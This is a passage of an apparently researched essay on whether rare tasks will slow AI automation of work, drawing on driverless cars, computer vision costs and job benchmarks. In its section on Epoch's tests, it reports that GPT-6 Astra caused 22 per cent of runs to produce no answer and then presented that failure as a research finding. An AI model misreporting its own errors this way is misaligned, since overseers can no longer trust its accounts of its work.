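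Transfer could still help by making a model better at learning from correction. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems in conversation with a teacher. The models then made better use of feedback on programming problems, although their first attempts were no better than before. A clerk's AI system with this skill might get its first garnished wage payment wrong but need only one comment from a colleague to correct it.

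### Learning on the job

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests something closer to what a new employee does. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of assignments covering 89 roles. Each series has five levels, and later levels draw on files, preferences and lessons from earlier ones. In one series, an engineer lists the faults in an old chip design, diagnoses one of them, adapts the repairs, gets them approved and writes a warning for customers. An AI system had to pass each level to reach the next, and in one version it could retry once after feedback.

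The best system tested, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 47.7 per cent of levels and finished 23.3 per cent of the series. These scores understate the system's ability because a level has 27 requirements on average, missing one fails the level, and every level after a failure also counts as failed. The system passed 86 per cent of first levels and, at each later level, between 66 and 85 per cent of those it reached. Even at those rates, having to pass four or five levels in a row leads to a low final score. Newer models might do better.

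The scores don't show how much the systems learned from experience. A system might pass the fourth level because it remembered the first three, or because it could have passed the fourth anyway. *Continual Learning Exam* proposes running the same test again while erasing the system's memory before each new series. The difference between the two sets of scores would show how much the system had carried over from one series to another.

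### Comparing rare tasks with common ones

None of these experiments compares rare tasks with equally difficult common ones, though that comparison would do most to settle the disagreement. Researchers could collect the tasks from the records of many workplaces. In the 1/k job, 100 clerks do more than 40,000 tasks a month, including five or six of even the rarest kind. The researchers would then pair each rare task with a common one that takes a competent newcomer about as long and goes wrong about as often.

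Researchers could test whether skill at common tasks carries over to rare ones by having AI systems attempt both kinds at one firm, with the same instructions and access to the firm's files. Some systems would also get one or five examples of each task, and some would have their memory cleared between tasks. To reliably distinguish a 90 per cent success rate from an 80 per cent one, the researchers would need about 200 tasks of each kind. They would also have to record the hours people spent preparing the systems, since a rare task that takes a week to set up may never be worth automating.

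If AI did about as well on the rare tasks as on the common ones, rarity alone would be no reason to expect a long delay. If it did much worse and needed many examples to catch up, that would be the evidence the long-tail argument now lacks. Repeating the test with each new model, without training it on the rare tasks, would show whether progress on common tasks was narrowing the difference.

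## What driverless cars and computer vision show about the last few per cent

Until researchers run that comparison, the closest evidence comes from driving and image recognition, which engineers have spent decades trying to automate.

### Driverless cars from 1986 to 2026

In 1986, Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that could drive itself on roads. In about 2014, Andrej Karpathy, who later led development of Tesla's self-driving software, rode around Palo Alto in a car from the Google project that became Waymo. The car made no mistakes, and he thought the technology was very close to ready.

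Car companies made plans on the same assumption. In 2018 Waymo arranged to buy up to 20,000 cars from Jaguar and up to 62,000 minivans from Chrysler. In 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that over a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Waymo had only about 2,000 cars in August 2025, and several rivals had given up by then. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2021, and in December 2024 General Motors ended the robotaxi business of Cruise, which had once been valued at $30 billion.

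Waymo began removing the safety drivers from its cars in 2020. Its service grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 (eWeek, *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*). By September 2026, the public could use it in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month, it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). But they drive only a little over 4 million miles a week, or about one in every 15,000 miles that Americans drive.

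Tesla is far behind. In September 2026 it announced that its robotaxis had driven one million miles without a supervisor on board, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By November it offered rides without an onboard supervisor in seven cities, all in Texas and Florida (IT之家, 2026, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*).

Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a driver by June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had about 3 crashes with serious injuries, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles and also counted less serious crashes. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often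 than human drivers* (2026). Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads it has already mapped, so these figures don't show how they would perform on an unfamiliar mountain road.

The cars also still need people. When a Waymo car can't identify which lane to take, it can stop and request help from an employee in a remote centre, who chooses the lane or draws a path for it. The employee doesn't have to watch the road all the time, so one person can help many cars if each car can detect when it needs help and stop safely. Karpathy said in October 2025 that companies hadn't really removed the person, only moved them out of sight, and by that standard driving a robotaxi is still not fully automated.

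### The nines of reliability

Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel that driverless cars had taken so long because, in his experience, each further "nine" of reliability takes about as much work as the one before. A demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, 99 per cent is two nines and 99.9 per cent is three. He guessed that Tesla had got through two or three nines in his five years there.

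Suppose every trip is ten miles long, a failure is a trip on which the car would crash, and each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes two years.

| Trips without a failure | Miles per failure | Years after the 90% car |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 0 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 4 |
| 99.99% | 100,000 | 6 |
| 99.999% | 1,000,000 | 8 |

The human drivers in the Insurance Institute's study crashed about once every 246,000 miles, and Waymo's cars about once every 781,000. On this schedule, a car would reach the human drivers' crash rate nearly seven years after the 90 per cent car, and Waymo's current rate a year after that. Waymo took about six years to get from Karpathy's perfect ride to its first cars without safety drivers. That is close to the schedule partly by luck, since Karpathy's guess was loose and concerned a different company.

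The table also shows why the ride misled him. A car that crashes every 100 miles still completes nine out of ten such trips, so he couldn't tell from one perfect trip whether the car was that dangerous or a thousand times safer.

The car's failures keep becoming ten times rarer every two years, but progress measured in percentages seems to slow almost to a stop, because the effort that once took the car from 90 to 99 per cent later takes it from 99.99 to 99.999. The wait is long because a car needs so many of these tenfold reductions. A job that AI only has to do right 99 per cent of the time would need just one more after reaching 90 per cent.

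Karpathy's rule also suggests that engineers deal with many rare situations at once. If making failures ten times rarer meant handling ten times as many kinds of situation, and each kind took the same effort, each nine would take about ten times as much work as the last. If the work stays constant instead, later improvements must each cover many more situations. People who expect a short tail are counting on this kind of transfer.

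A large fleet also often encounters rare situations. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles. Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week, which is nearly that distance each day, so they encounter a once-in-a-lifetime situation almost every day.

### What caused the delay

Rare situations were probably the main obstacle to driverless cars until 2020, and they remain a problem. In 2021 Drago Anguelov, who has led research at Waymo, said that handling situations with almost no examples was still an open research problem in machine learning. In October 2025 Waymo was still working on driving in snow.

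Regulation explains much less of the early delay. Texas has allowed cars without drivers since 2017, so a company with a good enough car could have started there years before any did. Regulators mattered more when something went wrong. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors ended Cruise's robotaxi business 14 months later.

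The risk of a fatal error delays the rollout of even a car that already drives well, because proving it safe takes so long. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road. A fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was lower than that average. At 1,000 miles per car per week, the 600 or so cars that Waymo had in 2020 would have needed nearly eight years, while 4,000 cars would need a little over one. Waymo didn't wait for that much evidence, and less serious crashes give an earlier indication of safety, but a company has good reason to expand slowly if a single death could ruin it.

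Cost has probably been the main limit on Waymo's growth since 2020. The company had agreements for up to 82,000 vehicles but used only a small part of them. Karpathy thought it ran so few cars because they weren't economical. Hubbard found that Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger, so it pays for almost two miles of driving for every one it sells. Some of the cost comes from rare situations, because Waymo employs remote staff and maps each city in detail partly to handle them.

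The gap of about six years between a perfect ride and the first cars without safety drivers is therefore the best estimate of how long rare situations alone delayed the technology. The slow growth since then is weaker evidence for the long-tail argument, because much of the slowness would have occurred even if the cars had never met anything unusual.

### What it cost to automate seeing

Software that recognises what is in an image rarely has to react within seconds, so computer vision is a better test of how much cost alone can delay automation. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, went through nearly 20,000 O\*NET tasks and found 414 in American businesses that such software might do, such as checking products for defects or making sure that a tray holds the right items. They then estimated the cost of automating each task:

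1. They asked people familiar with the task how accurate a worker has to be and what it would cost to collect more data, and received nine answers per task on average.
2. They calculated how many example images a system would need to be equally accurate.
3. They added the cost of computing and yearly retraining, plus $1,765,000 for engineers to build the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it.
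4. They compared the total over five years with what each firm pays people to do the task.

Their example is a small bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, or $72,000 over five years. Building and maintaining the system would cost nearly $3 million, before spending on data and computing. A bakery would need more than 200 bakers to recover that cost.

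| How firms get the system | Share of pay for vision tasks that is worth automating |
|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own at full cost | 23% |
| Each firm builds its own with a small team, free data and free computing | 49% |
| One system per task serves the whole economy | 88% |

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by two of the same researchers, compares the 23 per cent with the 80 per cent of vision tasks that were technically feasible to automate. The gap comes largely from *last-mile cost*, the cost of fitting a working AI system to a particular workplace or use. Most of these tasks are rare only within a single firm, not across the economy. A firm often doesn't have enough people doing a task to justify a system for it, as Neil Thompson explains in Stackpole's *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?*

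High accuracy was especially expensive because, in the formula that Svanberg and colleagues used, halving the error rate takes about 320 times as many images. Adding a nine, which means cutting the error rate to a tenth, takes about 200 million times as many. If anything similar holds for driving, Karpathy's steady progress must have come mostly from better methods, since nobody could have collected that much more data. But the formula comes from systems that were at most 95 per cent accurate, and around 40 per cent of the tasks needed more than that. The study's engineering costs also came from a single project, which wasn't about images.

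*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models firms that can automate part of a task and leave the uncertain cases to people. In one example, a small system that sorts images into two categories replaces 80 per cent of the human labour. A system with four times the data, five times the training and a model 20 times as large replaces 91 per cent. Many firms would therefore save more by automating only part of the task. When each firm builds its own system, it is worth automating work that accounts for 10.8 per cent of the pay for vision tasks, with 8.4 points coming from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation.

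Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be permanent, but their results support this only where firms can't share a system. If one system served the whole economy, 99.6 per cent of the pay would be worth automating, nearly all of it through full automation. The last few per cent of a task are therefore expensive mainly because so few firms share the cost. Sharing across the whole economy is unlikely, though, because suppliers have to win over each customer and firms may keep their data to themselves.

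### What general models have changed

Both studies estimated the cost of systems built for a single task. Engineers took a model already trained on ordinary images and trained it further for that task. A general model that needs only written instructions could make much of that work unnecessary.

Al-Hamadani (2025), in *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?*, compared a specialised object detector with two general models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4. Preparing the detector to find 100 kinds of object cost about $11,600, mostly to pay people to label images. Gemini cost nothing to prepare and $0.00025 per image, so it was cheaper for fewer than about 55 million images.

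The general models were less accurate on common objects, though, scoring 69 and 71 per cent compared with 91 per cent for the detector. On rare equipment, such as metal printers and ultrasound probes, they scored only 25 to 40 per cent, while the detector couldn't recognise objects outside its training. Al-Hamadani had only 100 images of rare equipment, but *Roboflow100-VL* (2025) found a similar weakness across 100 specialised sets of images. Most models that had seen few or no examples struggled to reach 10 per cent on a standard score for finding and labelling objects.

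These models are now well out of date, and newer ones may do much better. Some of the difficulty is due more to missing local knowledge than to the model. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review of factory inspection, points out that a written instruction can mention scratches, but the factory has to decide whether a particular small mark on a particular material is acceptable. Svanberg and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wanted software to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and they doubted that any general model would have been trained on enough images of those parts. A current model might identify the parts if the firm gave it the catalogue along with each photograph.

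General models also reduce the cost of engineering, which was the bakery's largest expense. Early testers paid about $6 an hour for GPT-6 Astra, so 1,000 hours of an AI agent's work would cost $6,000. If that were enough to set up the ingredient checks, even the five-person bakery would save money, as long as running and maintaining the system cost less than about $13,000 a year. The 23 per cent is therefore a poor guide to what is worth automating now. But somebody still has to install the cameras, decide what counts as spoiled and notice when the system makes mistakes.

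### How far office work resembles driving

In both office work and driving, rare cases come up among ordinary ones, and an AI system has to notice when it needs help. If an accounting clerk's system doesn't recognise a suspicious email and sends a large payment to a fraudster, the money may be gone before anyone can intervene. Driverless cars are a reasonable precedent for tasks like this.

Most office errors are easier to catch than driving errors. Suppose AI prepares 95 per cent of payments correctly, and a check before the money leaves catches nine out of ten mistakes. Then 99.5 per cent of payments go out correctly, which adds a nine of reliability without a better model. The gain is smaller if another AI system does the checking and tends to make the same mistakes. Office work can also wait, so an odd invoice can be left until a colleague has time to look at it, while a car in a busy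 junction needs an answer much sooner.

General models also spread more easily than driverless cars. Waymo has to buy a car for every few dozen rides a day and map each new city, and its driving technology has little other use. A software company can give all its customers a better model on the same day, and much of what the model can do for clerks is also useful to lawyers and engineers. The cost of developing it is therefore shared across many jobs, although each workplace still has its own last-mile cost.

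In other ways, office work is harder to automate than driving. Driving is a single task with a clear goal, and the cars record what they encounter. A clerk's rare tasks have many different goals and often leave poor records. A crash is obvious at once, but a firm might not discover a wrongly recorded credit note until an auditor asks about it years later.

How long the last few per cent take also depends on the pace of progress. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled every four months. If its failure rate on office tasks halved at the same pace, each extra nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold cut in failures, would take about 13 months, compared with two years in the driving example. But reliability may improve more slowly, because a model fails some tasks however often it tries.

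## What tests on real work show

AI's failure rate on ordinary office tasks has fallen much more slowly than the length of the software tasks it can complete has grown. In the largest test of separate tasks, the failure rate was taking more than two years to halve, and the best models of late 2025 still failed on almost 30 per cent of tasks. AI does worse on whole projects. By July 2026, the best system tested could match professional freelancers on 16 per cent of a set of projects. A long tail of rare tasks might explain these scores, but so might weak general skills or strict grading.

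### Thousands of separate tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, ran the MIT test which found that AI could do roughly 50 to 75 per cent of text-based tasks. It had four steps:

1. GPT-4 picked out about 11,800 O\*NET tasks on which a language model could save at least a tenth of a worker's time.
2. GPT-5 wrote short examples of these tasks, each containing all the information needed to do it.
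3. Language models released between June 2023 and August 2025, 41 in all, wrote answers of up to 700 words.
4. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five answers to each example, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 out of 9 meant that the answer was just good enough to use without edits.

The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings. Across all models, 60 per cent of answers scored at least 7, and 27 per cent were better than an average worker's. Legal work had the lowest success rate, 50 per cent, while office and administrative work reached 64 per cent. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in mid-2024 to above 70 per cent in late 2025.

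Mertens and colleagues found that AI gets better at many tasks together rather than mastering them in sudden jumps. Its success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long. Newer models were better by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and in almost every group of occupations. This is evidence against the premise that each kind of task needs its own effort, because AI companies can hardly have worked on thousands of office tasks one at a time.

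However, the test left out much of what makes rare tasks hard. Every example came with the relevant facts, whereas a clerk tracing a missing invoice spends most of the time finding them. The models also didn't have to open files, use software or ask a colleague a follow-up question. The scores therefore probably overstate how well the models would do in a real office. On the other hand, the raters saw no answers by human workers, and a competent colleague wouldn't score 7 every time either.

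### Why the last few per cent take longest

If progress continues at the same pace, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88 to 97 per cent by 2030, depending on task length. If success requires work at least as good as an average employee's, they expect 85 to 96 per cent by then, and near-perfect success by about 2035.

The wait for near-perfect success follows from the logistic curve they fitted to the ratings. In such a curve, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) grow by the same factor every year. In the MIT data that factor is roughly 1.5. Starting from 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, it gives these dates:

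| Success rate | Successes per failure | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | Late 2025 |
| 90% | 9 | Early 2029 |
| 99% | 99 | Late 2034 |
| 99.9% | 999 | Mid-2040 |

The success rate rises 20 points in just over three years, but the next 9 points take nearly six. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate also takes nearly six years. It would take 13 months if the failure rate halved as fast as the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles.

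An AI doing an accounting clerk's 20 tasks a day would produce two or three bad results a day at a success rate of 88 per cent, and three a week at 97 per cent. The clerk might still have to pay attention to every task, like the driver of a car that needs help on one trip in 100.

Rare tasks don't cause this slow finish, since the curve would look the same if every task were equally common. Nobody has observed the top of the curve. Most of the examples had success rates between 44 and 67 per cent at the start of the period, so the dates for 99 per cent and above assume that the curve keeps its shape. Mertens and colleagues treat their projections as an upper bound, because computing power may not keep growing so fast. But the newest model they tested dates from August 2025, so the test doesn't show whether later models have kept to the trend or beaten it.

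### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale, consists of 240 real freelance projects, including floor plans, animated advertisements, jewellery designs, audio, data analysis and web apps. Human judges compare AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects on which AI's work is at least as good. The rate measures how much of the work AI could automate, not how much it has automated.

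In October 2025, the best system succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent, or about 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, which may do better. Some of the improvement came from the set-up rather than the models, because the newer systems had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised each draft.

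The odds of success on these projects rose about sevenfold in less than a year, compared with 1.5-fold a year in the MIT test. Because these rates differ so much, neither is a safe basis for estimating when full automation will arrive.

The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on whole projects stayed level or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. This suggests that projects don't fail simply because they have more steps. Five steps that each succeed 70 per cent of the time would all succeed 17 per cent of the time, which is close to Fable 5's score, but if that explained the failures, longer projects would fail more often. Models can't yet transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but in minutes they finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

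A project's requirements therefore seem to matter more than its length. When the test's designers sorted the failures of the first systems, they found poor quality in 45.6 per cent and incomplete or malformed work in 35.7 per cent. More recently, Fable 5 designed a much better engagement ring than earlier models did, but gave it crude, rounded prongs. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. These failures suggest that the models are weak at general skills, such as judging how something looks and operating design software. A model that improved at either might succeed on many more projects.

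In another sense, each of these projects is a rare task, because clients seldom ask for the same thing. By that measure, the rise from six projects to 38 is evidence for a short tail, because it came from better general models and software rather than from preparing an AI system for each brief.

Strict grading explains some of the low score. A second professional wouldn't match the original on every project either, so an AI system could replace many freelancers long before it scored 100 per cent. But a more lenient client would still have rejected most of the work. The Center for AI Safety describes three of Fable 5's projects in detail and judges that none of them would pass as finished.

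AI was also bad at spotting these failures. The Center built an automated judge that inspected the files as a client would. It ranked the models in almost the right order, but it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had passed 6.25 per cent. Human judges had therefore rejected at least about 65 per cent of the projects it passed. An office that relied on one AI system to catch another's mistakes could have the same problem.

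### Epoch's own work

Freelance projects come with a brief written for an outsider, but employees' tasks often depend on knowing how their organisation works. Epoch, a research group, therefore tested AI on tasks its own staff do regularly. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 of these tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the requirements for human work, but that Epoch would have rejected every result or asked for revisions.

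In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 met 82 per cent of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 per cent. None of the six models tested met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

A model can improve a lot in such a test without passing a single task, much as the mortgage software handled most items but left most applications unfinished. If a task has ten independent requirements, a model that meets 65 per cent of requirements would pass the task about 1 per cent of the time. A model that meets 82 per cent would pass 14 per cent of the time, and one that meets 95 per cent would pass 60 per cent of the time. If Epoch's tasks are at all like this, several could become automatable within a short period, after a long period in which none did.

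But the missing requirements are often the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from but still produced a cluttered chart. Hong also found that models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the main findings and preferred their own work to better work by people.

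None of this is good evidence for a long tail, because Epoch chose tasks that its staff do regularly. If AI can't yet plan an experiment as well as an employee who does so all the time, then some common work also remains to be automated, and AI's poor judgement explains that more than rarity does. Epoch's staff also set a demanding standard, and a busier or less careful employer might accept some of the work they would reject.

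AI fails every task in the test partly because Epoch removed one, making a basic chart, that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably on its first attempt. Staff now partly automate that step. Hong and colleagues expect staff to hand over other tasks in the same way once AI can do them to the required standard.

### Why hour-long ability hasn't automated hour-long work

METR's measurements of software tasks seem hard to reconcile with these results. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 12 hours. Because METR had few tasks that long, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. From May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

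METR gives three reasons why a model that can often do 12-hour tasks in its tests hasn't already automated most one-hour tasks at work. First, the test tasks are almost all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Second, they have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, unlike most jobs. Third, the task lengths are based on how long skilled people take when they are new to the material. An experienced accounting clerk might need ten minutes for a task that takes a newcomer two hours, so a model that can do that task may save the firm only ten minutes.

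Employers also need AI to succeed more than half the time. In the MIT test, the best models reached 80 per cent success only on tasks that took a person about five minutes or less. METR doesn't report the task length at which models are 99 per cent reliable, because measuring it would require many more tasks and even a few faulty ones would distort the result.

The lengths are less precise than the smooth trend suggests. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the human times might lower its figures for the best models by about 30 per cent, with a plausible range of 0 to 60 per cent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one, but that difficulty rose steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is therefore much harder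 than going from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases. In forecasts that count doublings, such as Newman's for projects of 100 person-years, these are equal steps.

Records of AI use inside AI companies give shorter times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work by the company's own researchers. Drawing on it, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded on 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed on 75 per cent of complex programming tasks in inference (running trained models).

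*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these records with what METR's trend would predict. By Naam's estimate, the best models in September should have completed 26.7-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time. The equivalent figures from real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of the gap comes from comparing different models. For the same models, the predicted lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the predicted lengths from Epoch's index of general capabilities, not from METR's measurements, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But conversion error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

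The gap shows how much harder real work is than a clean test, but it doesn't show that rare tasks are the reason. Slow adoption is a poor explanation for the gap, because the figures come from work that people had already given to AI.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used in their November update (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the best models kept improving exponentially on some abilities but were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

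One likely reason is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful results, so it works best where a computer can check them, as in programming and mathematics. Both common and rare tasks can lack such a check. If this is the main obstacle, a better way to train judgement could make many kinds of task automatable at once, though progress will be slower if every workplace has its own standard of good judgement.

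### How many rare tasks the tests include

Tests of AI still miss most of the tasks on O\*NET, the standard list of job tasks, let alone the rare varieties within them. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 29 tests that cover 924 of O\*NET's 18,797 tasks, or about 5 per cent. Only 21 of 51 office and administrative occupations have a task with at least five test questions. Mercor builds such tests, so it has an interest in pointing out the gaps. It also left out tests that AI had already mastered.

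Scores also vary widely with the choice of tasks and the grading method. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that the best model scored 75.5 per cent on APEX-Agents, which covers tasks of several hours in banking, law and consulting. These tasks are about as long as many of the freelance projects, but Epoch AI notes that around 90 per cent of them call for a text answer, which graders compare with a list of requirements. By contrast, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12 per cent on its test, which is built around demanding fields such as chip design and materials science.

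| Test | Work | Requirement for success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | Separate tasks with written answers | Usable without edits | Above 70% on 1.5-hour tasks |
| Mercor | Banking, law and consulting tasks | Points on a list | 75.5% |
| Center for AI Safety | Whole freelance projects | At least as good as a professional's | 15.8% |
| Hong | Epoch's regular work | Good enough for a member of staff | No task passed |

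Whole projects don't always score lower than separate tasks. AI does best when the result is text and the requirements are explicit, and worst when it has to produce something visual or meet an unwritten standard. A rare task may well have no written standard, because people rarely write instructions for something that comes up every few years. Rarity would then matter indirectly, and a firm could reduce the problem by writing better instructions.

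Some tests do include problems that a worker might overlook. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives the example of Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The AI agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax exclusion worth up to $250,000. But it didn't warn her that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, a deadline she could miss if the sale fell through and she had to find another buyer. An accountant who has seen a few delayed sales would probably have mentioned the deadline.

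Researchers could use the MIT ratings to test the long-tail argument more directly than any of the scores above allow. The raters reported how often each task came up in their job and how long it took, so researchers could check whether AI does worse on rare tasks than on common ones of similar length and difficulty. The result would cover only rare tasks that appear on O\*NET's lists and for which somebody has already gathered the facts.

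### From test scores to jobs

Employers don't necessarily cut jobs when AI does well in tests, and those that have tested it most closely still rely on people. Mantell and Stewart's October newsletter, which gave the test's verdict as "not yet", also advertised openings at Epoch in research, design, product and media. Some of these jobs involve work that Epoch had just tried to automate. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, while OpenAI maintained that "humans are still central to AI development".

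Spending $23,000 a day comes to nearly $6 million over 250 working days. A company willing to spend that much on one researcher's agents isn't slow to adopt AI, so its researchers have presumably kept their jobs because the agents can't yet do all of their work. But these companies are growing and have unusual staff, so their hiring is a poor guide to what will happen to accounting clerks.

The US government expects employment of bookkeeping and accounting clerks to fall by only 6 per cent over a decade, yet Mertens and colleagues project that AI will be able to do most text-based tasks well before that decade ends. If both are right, most clerks will keep their jobs for years after AI can do most of their written work.

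Recording what the remaining clerks do all day would be more useful than measuring how far employment falls. A firm with a short tail of rare tasks could keep its clerks because it was slow to install the software, and a firm with a long tail could dismiss most of them and give the leftover tasks to the few who remained. If the remaining clerks still match ordinary invoices that AI could handle, slow adoption is the obstacle. If they spend their time on misdirected payments, flood-damaged receipts and other problems that the software keeps getting wrong, the long-tail argument has much better support.

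## Why forecasts of human-level AI and of full automation lie decades apart

AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the same chance for every job at 2116. The two questions are almost the same, so the 69-year gap may be due more to how they were asked than to the nature of work. If the gap does reflect the nature of work, something about jobs must be very hard to automate, which would strongly support the long-tail argument.

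### Two questions with nearly the same meaning

The research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 of them, offered them $50 each and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15 per cent (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version of the results, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in October 2025.

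AI Impacts asked 1,714 of the researchers about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked another 774 about *full automation of labor* (FAOL), which exists when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, so both questions are about automatable work. It also told them to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

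| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) nearly implies full automation of labor (FAOL). Machines that can do every task can match an accounting clerk's invoices and recover the double payments. They can also decide what to do next and remember what happened last year, because those are tasks too, so no work is left for the clerk or anyone else. FAOL may even be slightly easier to reach, since it requires only that somebody could build the machines. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) points out that HLMI logically can't come before FAOL. Even if a job is more than its tasks, as Steve Newman might argue, it would be strange if the difference took 69 years to automate.

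### What the questions made people think about

AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to the two questions, so the two groups should have had similar views about AI. The gap must therefore come mainly from the questions, which differ in several ways. Before answering about FAOL, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for it. People who answered about HLMI did none of this, and only they were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Grace and colleagues mention these differences but write that they don't know what accounts for the gap.

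The median answers from 2016 give some clues.

| What machines could replace or do | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Truck drivers | 10 |
| Retail salespeople | 13.5 |
| Surgeons | 30 |
| Every task (HLMI) | 40 |
| AI researchers | 50 |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 90 |
| An occupation among the last to go | 100 |

The forecast date for automating every occupation is close to the date for one of the last occupations to be automated. Many people probably estimated when full automation of labor (FAOL) would arrive by thinking of the hardest job they could name, having just named one. People asked when AI could do every task had no such prompt and may have pictured ordinary tasks. The 2023 survey's list of 39 tasks included folding laundry and writing a convincing Taylor Swift song, and researchers gave all but six at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

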